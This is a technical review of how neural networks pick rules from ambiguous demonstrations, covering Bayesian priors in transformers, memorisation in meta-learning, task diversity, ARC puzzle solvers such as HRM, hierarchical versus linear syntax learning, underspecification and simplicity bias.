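Small networks can eliminate rules almost exactly. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on one-to-one mappings between 20 symbols, with a new mapping for each sequence. The network saw some input-output pairs and predicted the output for the next input. Since no two inputs share an output, each pair rules out one candidate output, and the remaining candidates are equally likely.

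The transformer, which had 2.67 million parameters, gave uncertainties that differed from the exact value by an average of 0.003 bits on 2,000 unseen mappings. A network of similar size without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate different parts of its input, was wrong by 1.85 bits. But all the mappings were equally common in training, so the experiment does not test whether a network stores an uneven prior.

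Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) tested this in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* They trained transformers on regression tasks, in which the hidden rule is a set of coefficients that links inputs to outputs. They then gave a trained network no examples, supplied random inputs one after another, and let it generate the outputs itself. Fitting coefficients to each generated series revealed the network's prior, meaning the probability it assigned to each rule before seeing any data. In a network trained on only eight tasks, the prior followed the training frequencies. The fitted coefficients were close to those of the eight tasks, rather than spread over the bell curve from which the researchers had originally drawn them.

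As the number of training tasks grew, the match weakened and the networks' beliefs after a few examples moved towards the whole bell curve, even though expecting only the training tasks would have given a lower training loss. With 32 tasks, the network first behaved as though any coefficients were possible and specialised in the training tasks only later. The strength of a stored convention may thus depend on task variety and training length as well as the generator's frequencies. When the network trained on eight tasks received examples from other tasks, its beliefs did not match what Bayes' rule gives for either those eight tasks or the whole bell curve. Aswadi and colleagues could not determine whether the network or their method caused this mismatch.

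Other departures are easier to explain. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that transformers approximate the ideal predictor less well when the inputs have more dimensions and the task mixture has more components. Müller and colleagues show that the original design of prior-data fitted networks cannot count identical examples, so it fails to become more confident after a long run of heads. They also note that training devotes computation to each kind of dataset in proportion to how common it is. A network trained on few examples of the touching rule may therefore apply it unreliably, even when a demonstration shows it plainly.

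For large language models, the evidence is less direct. One check has a model generate data from its own predictions and adds them to its context. These data contain no new information, so an ideal predictor's forecasts should stay the same on average. Müller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Falck, Wang and Holmes in which language models failed this check. Müller's group ran a small version on their own type of network, and its predictions narrowed slightly over the first few steps before stabilising. Kobialka and colleagues have since shown that even an exact Bayesian predictor can drift in such a check if the inputs carry information about the rule, so a failure is not conclusive by itself.

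*Learning Source Structure* (2026) uses the Bayesian predictor as a reference for testing networks and does not assume that they match it. Likewise, for generated puzzles, the formula gives the direction of the bias that a generator's unstated choices produce, but the size of that bias in a particular model has to be measured.

### Why mixed conventions are harder to learn

Reproducing the generator's frequencies is harder when the answers vary. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, analyse a network that must spread its probability evenly over k of the v tokens (words or symbols) in its vocabulary. They study mainly the last layer, which turns an internal representation of width w into probabilities, and find that ambiguity makes learning harder in several ways:

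- The number of contexts the layer can store is proportional to wv/k, so contexts with two possible continuations take up twice as much capacity as contexts with one.
- The width w must be at least 2k for the layer to represent every such distribution exactly.
- Early in training, the error falls at a rate proportional to 1/k. After a long training time t, the remaining error is about k(v − k)/(tv), which is roughly proportional to k when k is much smaller than v.
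- Training shows the network one sampled continuation at a time instead of the full distribution. This noise leaves a lasting error proportional to (k − 1)/(4k), which is zero for a single continuation and already half its maximum for two.

To test the theory, Zucchet and colleagues counted which words follow each pair of words in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They generated new text from these counts, so they knew the true probability of each next word, and trained a four-layer transformer with 4 million parameters on 100 million tokens of it. Among word pairs that occurred equally often, the network's error was larger for those with more possible continuations, and it gave some probability to words that never followed the pair. More parameters or more training helped all word pairs about equally. A wider representation, or training on the full probabilities instead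 of sampled words, mainly helped the ambiguous pairs.

The pattern also appeared in ordinary language models. Zucchet and colleagues compared the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with the 13-billion-parameter version, which they used as a stand-in for the unknown true probabilities. The two models disagreed more on ambiguous contexts than on predictable ones of similar frequency. The trend was less clear than in the synthetic text, partly because the larger model is an imperfect reference and partly because the models could predict what followed some rare contexts by copying from earlier text.

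The requirement on width hardly matters for grid puzzles, because a cell has only ten possible colours and k is therefore at most ten. If the task leaves a question about touching open, a rectangle's first cell has two possible colours, and its colour determines the other cells. Capacity and sampling noise still matter, because both effects begin at k = 2. A network trained on a mixed generator may therefore miss the 80/20 split, or assign some probability to grids that neither rule would produce.

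A generator that always follows one convention avoids these difficulties, since each context then has one correct continuation. Zucchet and colleagues hypothesise that networks memorise deterministic sequences more readily than variable ones, but leave this for later work. If they are right, a fixed convention is easier for a network to memorise than a varying one, and nothing in the training loss shows that the convention is there.

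## When a model can ignore the examples altogether

The ideal predictor relies on the generator's tendencies only where the demonstrations are ambiguous. A real network can also ignore clear demonstrations if the query alone reveals which rule applies, because it then doesn't need them to answer the training tasks.

### Complete memorisation

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, described this failure in meta-learning, where a model trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. In one experiment, each task concerns a single object, such as a sofa. The demonstrations are pictures of the object, each labelled with its angle of rotation, and the query is another picture of it. The angles are measured from a reference pose that differs between objects, so only the demonstrations can reveal the reference pose of an unfamiliar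 object.

The training set contained 50 objects, so a network could recognise the object in the query and recall its reference pose from the weights. Such a network also handles new pictures of those 50 objects, whereas ordinary overfitting causes errors on new inputs to a familiar task. It fails on new objects because it has no stored pose for them and never learned to infer one from the demonstrations.

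Yin and colleagues define *complete memorisation* as

I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0,

where x* is the query, ŷ* is the model's answer, and D and θ are again the demonstrations and the weights. The mutual information I measures how much the demonstrations tell us about the model's answer once we know the query and the weights. If it is zero, changing the demonstrations does not change the answer. This does no harm when the query really is enough. It becomes a problem when the correct answer y* depends on the demonstrations much more than the model's answer does.

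Tasks are *mutually exclusive* if no single function from queries to answers solves them all. Suppose one task labels dogs 0 and cats 1, and another does the reverse. A picture of a dog then has two possible answers, and a model needs the demonstrations to choose between them. The pose tasks are not mutually exclusive, because each object looks different and has one reference pose. A collection of grid puzzles can have the same weakness if each puzzle looks distinctive.

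Yin and colleagues tested two kinds of model. MAML learns starting weights, then adapts them to each task's demonstrations with a few steps of gradient descent. A conditional neural process (CNP) condenses the demonstrations into a summary and combines it with the query. On 15 new objects, with angles scaled to run from 0 to 10, the mean squared error was 5.39 for MAML and 8.48 for the CNP. If the angles are evenly spread, answering 5 every time gives an error of about 8.3, so the CNP did no better than a constant guess.

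Yin and colleagues found the same failure with Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each task showed one example of each of 20 characters, numbered 1 to 20, and asked for the number of a new drawing of one of them. Researchers normally shuffle the numbers for every task, but Yin and colleagues gave each character a permanent number. MAML's starting weights then classified 99.2% of the training queries correctly before adapting to any demonstrations. The adapted model scored 7.8% on new characters, where chance is 5%.

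### Penalising what the weights store

Shuffling the answers is not always possible. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions, in which each patient is a task and the patient's medical history provides the demonstrations. Nobody can assign drugs to symptoms at random, so the researchers changed the training objective instead of the tasks.

Their method puts a price on the information that comes from the query or the weights, so that the demonstrations become the cheapest source. In the version that penalises weights, each weight is a random draw from a bell curve whose mean and width the network learns. Training minimises

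prediction loss + β · KL(q(θ) ‖ r(θ)),

where q(θ) is the learned distribution of the weights, r(θ) is a fixed standard bell curve, and β sets the price. Storing 50 reference poses pushes q further from r than storing a general method for reading a pose from examples. The penalty applies only to weights that do not take part in adapting to the demonstrations.

With this penalty, the pose error fell from 5.39 to 2.26 for MAML and from 8.48 to 2.89 for the CNP. Accuracy on new Omniglot characters rose from 7.8% to 83.3%. The starting weights scored only 5% on the training queries, as they should when the model needs the demonstrations. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, reduced the CNP's pose error only to 6.86. β also needs tuning. If it is too small, the model memorises, and if it is too large, the weights cannot hold enough information to do the task.

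Another version limits the information that passes from the query through the network's internal activations. It worked less reliably. Yin and colleagues suspect that the network computed the answer early and passed on only that, which took few bits and so incurred little penalty. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, instead rewarded models for arriving at different internal parameters for different tasks, and reported accuracy gains of about 36% on Omniglot.

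In the pose experiments, the models that memorised had a lower training error than those that used the demonstrations, so a developer choosing by training error would have wrongly picked a model that memorised.

### Changing the answers from task to task

In *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) changed the data instead. For each task, they drew a random key ε and used it to alter the answers in both the demonstrations and the query. In the pose tasks, the key is an offset added to every angle. A network that recognises the sofa and remembers its reference pose now gets the wrong answer unless it works out the offset from the demonstrations.

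They prove that if y' is the altered answer, and the query and y' together determine the key and the original answer, then

H(y' | x*) = H(y* | x*) + H(ε).

The key adds H(ε) bits of entropy that the query cannot resolve, so the model has to get at least that much information from the demonstrations. For example, four equally likely offsets add two bits. Ordinary data augmentation, such as rotating a photograph of a dog and keeping the label "dog", adds none.

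Rajendran and colleagues used Mini-ImageNet to separate the effect of shuffling labels from that of adding variety. Each task had five numbered classes of photographs, with one example of each. When the groups of classes and their numbers were both fixed, MAML scored 30.2% on new classes. Shuffling the numbers within the same groups raised the score to 42.7%, and forming new groups as well raised it to 46.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the same class different numbers in different tasks.

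Models that can memorise do not always do so. MAML reached 98.1% on Omniglot tasks with five characters, even with fixed numbers, when Rajendran and colleagues stopped training early. On Mini-ImageNet with fixed groups and numbers, the model either ignored the demonstrations or used them and still failed on new classes, depending on the random seed.

Randomisation also gives the model more to learn. In the pose tasks, drawing offsets from a continuous range made MAML fit even the training data poorly. Rajendran and colleagues switched to four fixed offsets, which reduced the error of MAML without weight decay from 3.74 to 2.34.

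Developers of grid-puzzle solvers do something similar when they recolour a whole task with one random permutation of the colours. In the puzzle where red cells gain yellow corners, a recoloured copy might have blue cells that gain green corners. A network that has stored "red gets yellow corners" fails on this copy, so it has to read the colours from the demonstrations. Rotating whole tasks does the same for directions. If a generator always stacks segments downwards, the rotated copies include stacks in all four directions.

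Recolouring a task changes its rule only if the rule depends on particular colours. If the rule is to keep the largest object, every recoloured copy has the same rule. Recolouring or rotating the puzzle with lines and rectangles doesn't change whether a touched rectangle counts as crossed. To randomise that convention, the generator must apply the crossing rule in some tasks and the touching rule in others.

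### When the lowest loss requires the demonstrations

Randomising a convention helps only if the demonstrations show which version applies. The lowest possible loss is H(y* | x*) for a model that ignores the demonstrations and H(y* | x*, D) for one that reads them. The difference, I(y*; D | x*), is the most that reading the demonstrations can lower the loss.

The table shows this for queries that contain a touched rectangle. In the top row, the generator uses the crossing rule in half the tasks and the touching rule in the other half, and the model can't tell from the query which rule applies. In the bottom row, the generator always uses the crossing rule.

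| | Demonstrations show what happens on touching | Demonstrations do not show it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule varies between tasks** | Loss of 1 bit without the demonstrations and 0 with them, so the model must read them | Loss of 1 bit either way, so the model can only learn how common each rule is |
| **Rule never varies** | Loss of 0 either way, so the model may read the rule or store it | Loss of 0 either way, and the model can only store the rule |

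The top left cell is the only one where a model must read the demonstrations to reach the lowest loss. This limits what over-specification can do by itself. If a developer follows Cole and Osman's advice and adds a clear demonstration of a touched rectangle to every task, but the generator still always applies the crossing rule, the tasks move from the bottom right cell to the bottom left. A model that stores the rule still has a loss of zero there, so it can ignore the new demonstrations, however many there are, unless the developer also varies the rule.

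A model needs the examples only if the variation occurs among queries that look alike. The reference pose varied between objects, but a model could identify the object from each picture, so the pose tasks in effect belonged in the bottom row. The same would happen if the generator drew touching tasks on a grey background and crossing tasks on a black one.

If the rule varies only occasionally, training only weakly rewards reading the demonstrations. When 1% of tasks use the touching rule, reading the demonstrations lowers the loss by at most 0.08 bits on each query with a touched rectangle, compared with 1 bit when tasks are split evenly between the two rules.

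### How varied the tasks must be

A network trained on a limited number of tasks can also use the demonstrations to identify which of those tasks it has been given, then apply the rule it has stored for that task. Its answer depends on the demonstrations, so this isn't complete memorisation, but the network still fails on a new rule.

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with two ideal predictors: a memorising predictor, whose prior covers only the training tasks, and a generalising predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution those tasks came from. In three settings (drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification), transformers trained on more tasks behaved less like the memorising predictor and more like the generalising one. With an intermediate number of tasks, they behaved like the generalising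 predictor early in training and like the memorising one later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which memorising gives a lower training loss but becomes a more complex solution as the number of tasks to store grows, so networks take longer to learn it.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced this shift to separate circuits inside a two-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. To predict a sequence, the network can count which state has followed which so far, and this works for any chain. It can also identify the chain and recall its stored probabilities. They found two thresholds:

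- Below the lower threshold, the memorising circuit forms before the counting circuit can, and the network never learns to handle new chains.
- Between the thresholds, the network learns to count, but abandons this for memorisation if training continues. The switch comes later as K approaches the upper threshold.
- Above the upper threshold, the network cannot reliably store and retrieve the chains, so it keeps counting.

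A developer who tests a model only once, early in training, may therefore find that it generalises but miss the later decline. Gibson and colleagues also note that a model needs a shorter sequence to identify a known chain than to estimate a new one. Grid puzzles have only a few demonstrations, which may favour recognition there too.

The training loss doesn't show the difference. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), it fell steadily whether the training tasks were few or many, but the loss on new tasks rose when the training tasks were few and fell when they were many. More diverse training tasks can also make a model less accurate on those tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports that diversity narrowed the gap between training tasks and new ones for both a kernel learner and a feature learner. The kernel learner lost accuracy on its training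 tasks in the process, while the feature learner mainly improved on new tasks.

The range of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies linear rules, each represented by a point on a sphere, and draws the training rules from a cap around one pole. The networks handled rules near the opposite pole only when the cap reached about 120 degrees from its centre, regardless of the sphere's dimension. By analogy, a million tasks from one narrow family of grid puzzles may teach a model less about unfamiliar rules than one might expect from their number.

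### Copying by position or by content

Diversity can change what a network learns even when a shortcut would solve every training task. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) showed this with a copying problem in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. Each sequence contains ℓ irrelevant symbols, a trigger symbol, an answer symbol, ℓ more irrelevant symbols, and the trigger again. The network must then repeat the answer symbol.

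A network can look for the earlier trigger and copy the symbol after it, a mechanism called an *induction head*. But both stretches of irrelevant symbols have the same length ℓ, so the answer is always in the middle of the sequence. With ℓ = 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A network that has learned to copy from the middle gets every training sequence right but fails when the two stretches differ in length.

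Kawata and colleagues prove that, in a one-layer transformer after one large training step on each of its two weight matrices, the outcome depends on the *max-sum ratio*

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ),

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with length ℓ. Each length strengthens its own link between two positions, roughly in proportion to q_ℓ / ℓ. All lengths strengthen the same link between a trigger and the symbol after it. The ratio therefore compares the strongest positional habit with the combined support for copying by content.

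If every sequence has the same length, R is 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, R is 0.41, and for the range from 3 to 8 it is 0.27. The network learns the induction head when R is below a threshold inversely proportional to the number of different triggers. More triggers make the induction head harder to learn because each trigger appears less often, so its link to the next symbol is weaker.

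Longer sequences lower R but take more compute to process. Kawata and colleagues calculate which mix of lengths needs the least compute to reach an R of 1 divided by the number of triggers. In that mix, each length's share is proportional to the length, up to a maximum length equal to the number of triggers.

In their experiments, a wider range of lengths improved accuracy on sequences with unequal stretches. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training also improved, but more gradually. Copying from the middle still solved the training data perfectly throughout, as in the bottom left cell of the table. Varied data can therefore lead a network to use the content of its context even when the lowest loss does not require it, but this result comes from a single copying problem. A grid generator that always shows the decisive case in the third demonstration may similarly lead a model to rely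 on position, which shuffling the demonstrations would discourage.

### Puzzles stored under an identity label

Some grid-puzzle solvers never receive the demonstrations as context. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network from the Singapore company Sapient, receives only an input grid and a label that identifies the puzzle. A table converts the label into an *embedding*, a list of learned numbers that the network uses to determine which transformation to apply.

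HRM does not receive the demonstrations when it answers, so its design meets Yin and colleagues' definition of complete memorisation. The demonstrations still affect its answers, because HRM trains beforehand on the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles, though not on the answers to their queries. Their information is therefore already in the weights, θ, when the query arrives. In its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize describes this kind of training as making the weights represent a program that solves the task.

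ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examined how much HRM learns from other puzzles. The model scored 41% on the public evaluation tasks from the first version of ARC after training on 960 tasks, and still scored 31% when trained only on the 400 evaluation tasks. Most of its performance therefore came from fitting the puzzles it was tested on. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that putting the demonstrations in the context worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but that embeddings did much better on the small original one. This is consistent with the finding that networks need many varied tasks to learn in-context inference.

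Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested the Tiny Recursive Model, a 7-million-parameter successor to HRM, on the same 400 evaluation tasks, changing the labels but not the grids or the weights. The model scored 40% with the correct labels and 0% with a blank label or random ones.

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) calls the embedding "the only channel" between the demonstrations and the query in this family of models, so a steep drop was inevitable. But a score of zero also means that the model failed on every puzzle whose query might have hinted at the rule. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the label works like a key to a stored program, which the small network then runs. They inferred this from the model's behaviour and did not examine the embeddings.

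The tables that hold these programs are far larger than the networks that use them. In *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) count about 448 million learned numbers in the table for the first version of ARC, compared with 7 to 27 million in the networks. When they cut each embedding from 512 numbers to 8, accuracy on the ARC training set fell from about 50% to 38%.

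Every rotated or recoloured copy of a puzzle has its own entry in the standard table, so recolouring doesn't force these models to work out the colours from other examples. The label already identifies the permutation, supplying the key that Rajendran and colleagues deliberately left out of the query. Yin and colleagues produced the same effect with sine waves. When they added an input identifying each training wave's height, the CNP ignored the demonstrations and its curve followed that input.

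Zhao and colleagues replaced the standard table with separate parts for the puzzle, the rotation or reflection, and the colours, plus a short list of numbers for each copy. This used about a fifteenth as many parameters and raised accuracy on the first ARC version from 78.5% to 80.7%. With longer training, their full system reached 84% on that version and 46.7% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. Storing rules can therefore work well when a system is allowed to train on a puzzle's demonstrations before answering.

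A new puzzle has no entry in the table, so the system has to learn one. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) describes a method that starts with a random embedding and trains it together with the rest of the network on the new demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues can keep the shared weights fixed and learn only 512 numbers per puzzle. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a recurrent network that reads the demonstrations into a temporary memory before it works on the query, so a new puzzle's rule needs no table entry.

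## Which of the competing rules a network picks

A network can lower its loss by favouring the rule its generator uses more often, but only if the rules sometimes give different answers in training. If a generator never draws a touched rectangle, "recolour crossed rectangles" and "recolour crossed or touched rectangles" have the same training loss. How the network treats its first touched rectangle then depends on its architecture, its random starting weights, the training procedure and anything it learned earlier.

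### Sentences that fit two rules

Researchers study which rule a network picks by training it on data that fit two rules equally well, then testing it on examples where the rules give different answers. If the score measures agreement with one of the rules, a network that follows that rule scores 100%, a network that follows the other scores 0%, and a score in between means that the network applies neither rule consistently. In most of these experiments, the network learns a single rule from the whole training set and stores it in its weights, whereas a puzzle solver should infer a new rule for each task.

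The best-studied case is the formation of yes/no questions in English. An auxiliary verb moves to the front, so "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" When a sentence has two auxiliaries, two rules could determine which one moves. The *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the *hierarchical rule* moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the hierarchical rule turns into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Linguists have long debated how children learn the hierarchical rule if they rarely hear sentences on which the two rules differ.

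In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) gave the problem to recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. They trained 100 copies of each design from different random seeds and checked which auxiliary came first in the questions the copies produced. Two popular designs, the GRU and the LSTM, behaved differently with the same attention mechanism. On sentences where the competing rules give different answers, the typical GRU moved the main clause's auxiliary 78% of the time and the typical LSTM 5%.

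Part of the difference came from how the networks limit their internal values, which has nothing to do with grammar. A GRU keeps these values between −1 and 1, whereas part of an LSTM's memory has no limit. When McCoy and colleagues added the limit to the LSTM, its score rose from 5% to 43%, and when they removed it from the GRU, its score fell from 78% to 54%. They suggest that unlimited values make it easier to count words, and therefore to learn a rule about word order. In another design, the score ranged from 17% to 90% across copies that differed only in their random seed.

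A second task showed that the GRU had no general preference for sentence structure. The networks had to put "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, where the verb should agree with "zebra" (swims), not the nearest noun, "yaks" (swim). All the networks that read word by word, including the GRU, made the verb agree with the nearest noun almost every time. Only a network that received each sentence's correct grammatical tree, and processed the words along the tree's branches, learned the hierarchical rule in both tasks, with scores of 99% and 94%. When McCoy and colleagues gave it incorrect trees, the scores fell to 5% and 7%.

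### Evidence from neighbouring data

Transformers have no built-in tree structure, yet they often learn the hierarchical rule. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found that whether they do depends on what the training loss covers. They trained small transformers on five tasks of this kind, using five objectives. Only language modelling, which requires the network to predict every word of the input sentence as well as the answer, consistently led to hierarchical generalisation.

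The other sentences in the training data also affect which rule a network picks. The question task normally comes with a copying task, in which the network repeats a sentence. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) kept all the ambiguous questions and changed only the copied sentences. Some of these were centre-embedded, meaning that a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". When the copying task contained only centre-embedded sentences, most networks learned the hierarchical rule for questions, but when it contained no such sentences, all 50 networks failed to learn the rule. Every network in both groups scored 100% on ordinary test questions.

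Qin and colleagues explain that a network can predict most simple sentences from neighbouring words, but needs something like a tree to connect a subject with its verb when a clause separates them. This also helps explain the result of Ahuja and colleagues, whose data included such sentences in the copying task. A language model is trained to predict the words in these sentences, so keeping track of their structure lowers its loss. In a puzzle generator, tasks that never test a convention may likewise influence how a network resolves it.

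Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, asked whether such evidence carries over from one language to another. They used verb agreement, as in "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", where a model that follows the nearest noun would write "plays". They built two kinds of corpus from Wikipedia. The ambiguous corpus left out deeply nested sentences and every sentence with a noun between the subject and its verb. The disambiguating corpus put such sentences back.

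They trained the language model GPT-2-small on 50 million words and word pieces of a first language, using either ambiguous sentences alone or an equal mixture of the two kinds. They then trained it on the same amount of ambiguous English, freezing its transformer layers to preserve what they had learned. To test the model, they checked whether it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in pairs of English sentences that differed in the verb's form. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows accuracy on their main test, averaged over three random seeds.

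| First language | Accuracy after ambiguous data only | Accuracy after disambiguating data | Gain in points | Gain with no shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The gains were small, and even the best model was wrong on more than a third of the pairs. On a second test made from natural sentences, only the English-to-English gain was clear. The models trained on ambiguous data scored close to 50%, so they had no reliable preference for either the hierarchical or the linear rule.

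The last column comes from an experiment in which Yamaguchi and colleagues gave every word a new code in the second stage. The gain almost disappeared, even when both languages were English and had identical grammar. It returned in full when just 1,000 word pieces kept their old codes.

McCoy and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a GRU on both of their tasks and made only the questions unambiguous. Its score on the ambiguous tense task rose from 4% to only 17%. When they rewrote the tense sentences to contain auxiliaries, as the questions did, the score reached 99%. They suspect that the network did not transfer an abstract principle, because the question data happened to include the agreement pattern that the tense task required.

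In both studies, earlier or parallel evidence helped mainly when the new data shared words with the old. If a developer settles a convention in one puzzle generator, a network may not apply it to different-looking puzzles from another generator.

### Equal scores from different random seeds

With other things equal, the random seed can determine which rule a network learns. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 transformers on the question task for each setting they compared. When 10% of the copied sentences were centre-embedded, some networks scored 0% on the questions that distinguish the two rules, and others scored between 80% and 100%. Increasing that share made the hierarchical rule more common, but some networks still learned the linear rule even when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded.

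Making the networks larger did not remove the variation. With three layers, most networks scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and a few scored 0%. The larger networks were more consistent, but they did not all follow the same rule. Averaging such runs is misleading, since the mean could be 70% even if no network scored near 70%.

The rule can also change during a single run. Qin and colleagues tested their networks every 2,000 steps and found that some switched back and forth between the rules while their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. Runs that stabilized always settled on one rule or the other. When Ahuja and colleagues removed selected attention heads from trained networks, they found separate subnetworks for the two rules inside the same network. The separation disappeared when the training data included examples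 that fit only the hierarchical rule.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues had already shown that the problem extends to practical systems. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ elsewhere. They apply the term to the whole training procedure, not to a single task with too few demonstrations.

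In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. On the standard ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test poorly predicted its accuracy on the altered images. The same pattern appeared in a larger classifier trained on far more data, and in a system for detecting eye disease when it was tested on pictures from a type of camera not used in its training.

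D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a failure in which the training data reward a misleading cue. A classifier of skin lesions, for instance, learned to rely on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Retraining would produce the same flaw each time, because relying on the ink improves the score. Disagreement between seeds is a sign that the data leave a question open, but agreement does not prove that the data settle it. All 50 of Qin's networks trained without centre-embedded sentences missed the hierarchical rule, although their training questions fit it perfectly.

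### Features that are easy to learn

When two features always vary together, as when the largest object is always the red one, a network may find one of them easier to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how often it gives the correct answer, from its *availability*, how easily the network can extract and use it. When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. They could also prefer a more available feature that was wrong more often. For example, an image classifier favoured an object that covered more pixels over a smaller but more reliable one. Deeper networks relied more on the more available feature.

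Colour is probably more available than size in a grid puzzle. A network that receives each cell as a colour code can read the colour from a single cell, but must group and count cells to find the largest object. If the designer intended a rule about size but the largest object is red in the training examples, the network may learn a rule about colour instead, even though the program that produced the outputs never refers to colour.

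Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* that a model that generates images from descriptions learns a concept faster if changing that concept alters the image more. For instance, increasing the contrast between red and blue made the model learn colour sooner.

Park and colleagues also studied what happens when descriptions leave something out. They trained a model on pictures of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, each with a description of its colour and shape, and then asked it to draw a blue triangle, a combination absent from training. With complete descriptions, the model succeeded. When they hid the word "red" in some descriptions of red triangles, the model came to associate redness with the word "triangle", since the pictures were still red. As they hid the word more often, the triangles it drew for "blue triangle" changed from blue to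 purple and finally to red. When the word was always missing, the model drew only red triangles.

Models that drew the wrong image could sometimes draw the right one. With the word hidden in half of the descriptions, three of five models still failed on ordinary requests for a blue triangle after 2,000 training steps. But when Park and colleagues exaggerated the numbers that stand for "blue" in the request, the models drew blue triangles with 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps. The models could already vary colour and shape separately, but ordinary requests did not elicit this ability. Similarly, a puzzle solver that follows the wrong rule may have learned the right one too. The paired subnetworks that Ahuja and colleagues found also suggest this.

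### Whether networks pick the simplest rule

Many researchers describe such findings as a *simplicity bias*, a tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before complex ones, or instead of them. The claim needs a definition of "simple", and researchers disagree on one. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes, the number of parameters a model needs to learn the function, and the length of the shortest program that computes it. If "simple" just means "easy for networks to learn", the claim is true by definition and can't be used to predict which functions a network will learn.

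Ahuja and colleagues avoided this circularity by scoring grammars independently of the networks. They wrote hierarchical grammars, and linear ones that produce a sentence word by word, and calculated which best balanced a short description against a good fit to the training sentences. Transformers generalised hierarchically where a hierarchical grammar scored higher, but not in a case where a linear grammar did. This supports the claim, although it is a correlation across a few artificial datasets.

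Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, express the same balance as a sum,

L(h) + L(D | h),

where L(h) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule h, and L(D | h) is the number needed to describe the training data D once the rule is known. A rule that predicts the data well leaves little to add, so its second term is small. Suppose a complex rule takes 60 bits more to describe than a simple one, and each example that the simple rule gets wrong costs 6 bits to correct. The simple rule has the lower total until the training data contain ten such examples. Marty and colleagues found that networks on a partly artificial benchmark moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts as the amount of data grew.

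If both rules fit every training example, the second term is the same for both, so the simpler rule has the lower total however large the dataset is.

Simplicity only partly explains which rule a network picks. If networks followed a fixed ranking of rules by simplicity, every copy of a network would learn the same rule from the same data, but the copies trained by Zhao, Qin and colleagues learned different ones. The ranking also depends on the training method. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two common ways of updating weights, plain gradient descent and Adam, on artificial clusters of points. The same small network learned a straight boundary with gradient descent and a curved one, closer to the best possible, with Adam.

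Architecture also matters. Paren trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain layered networks without attention, to decide whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of bits was odd or even. This task gets harder as the string of bits gets longer. The transformers performed better with noisy labels but had difficulty learning the harder versions even with a lot of data, while the MLPs kept improving. The comparison is imperfect because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

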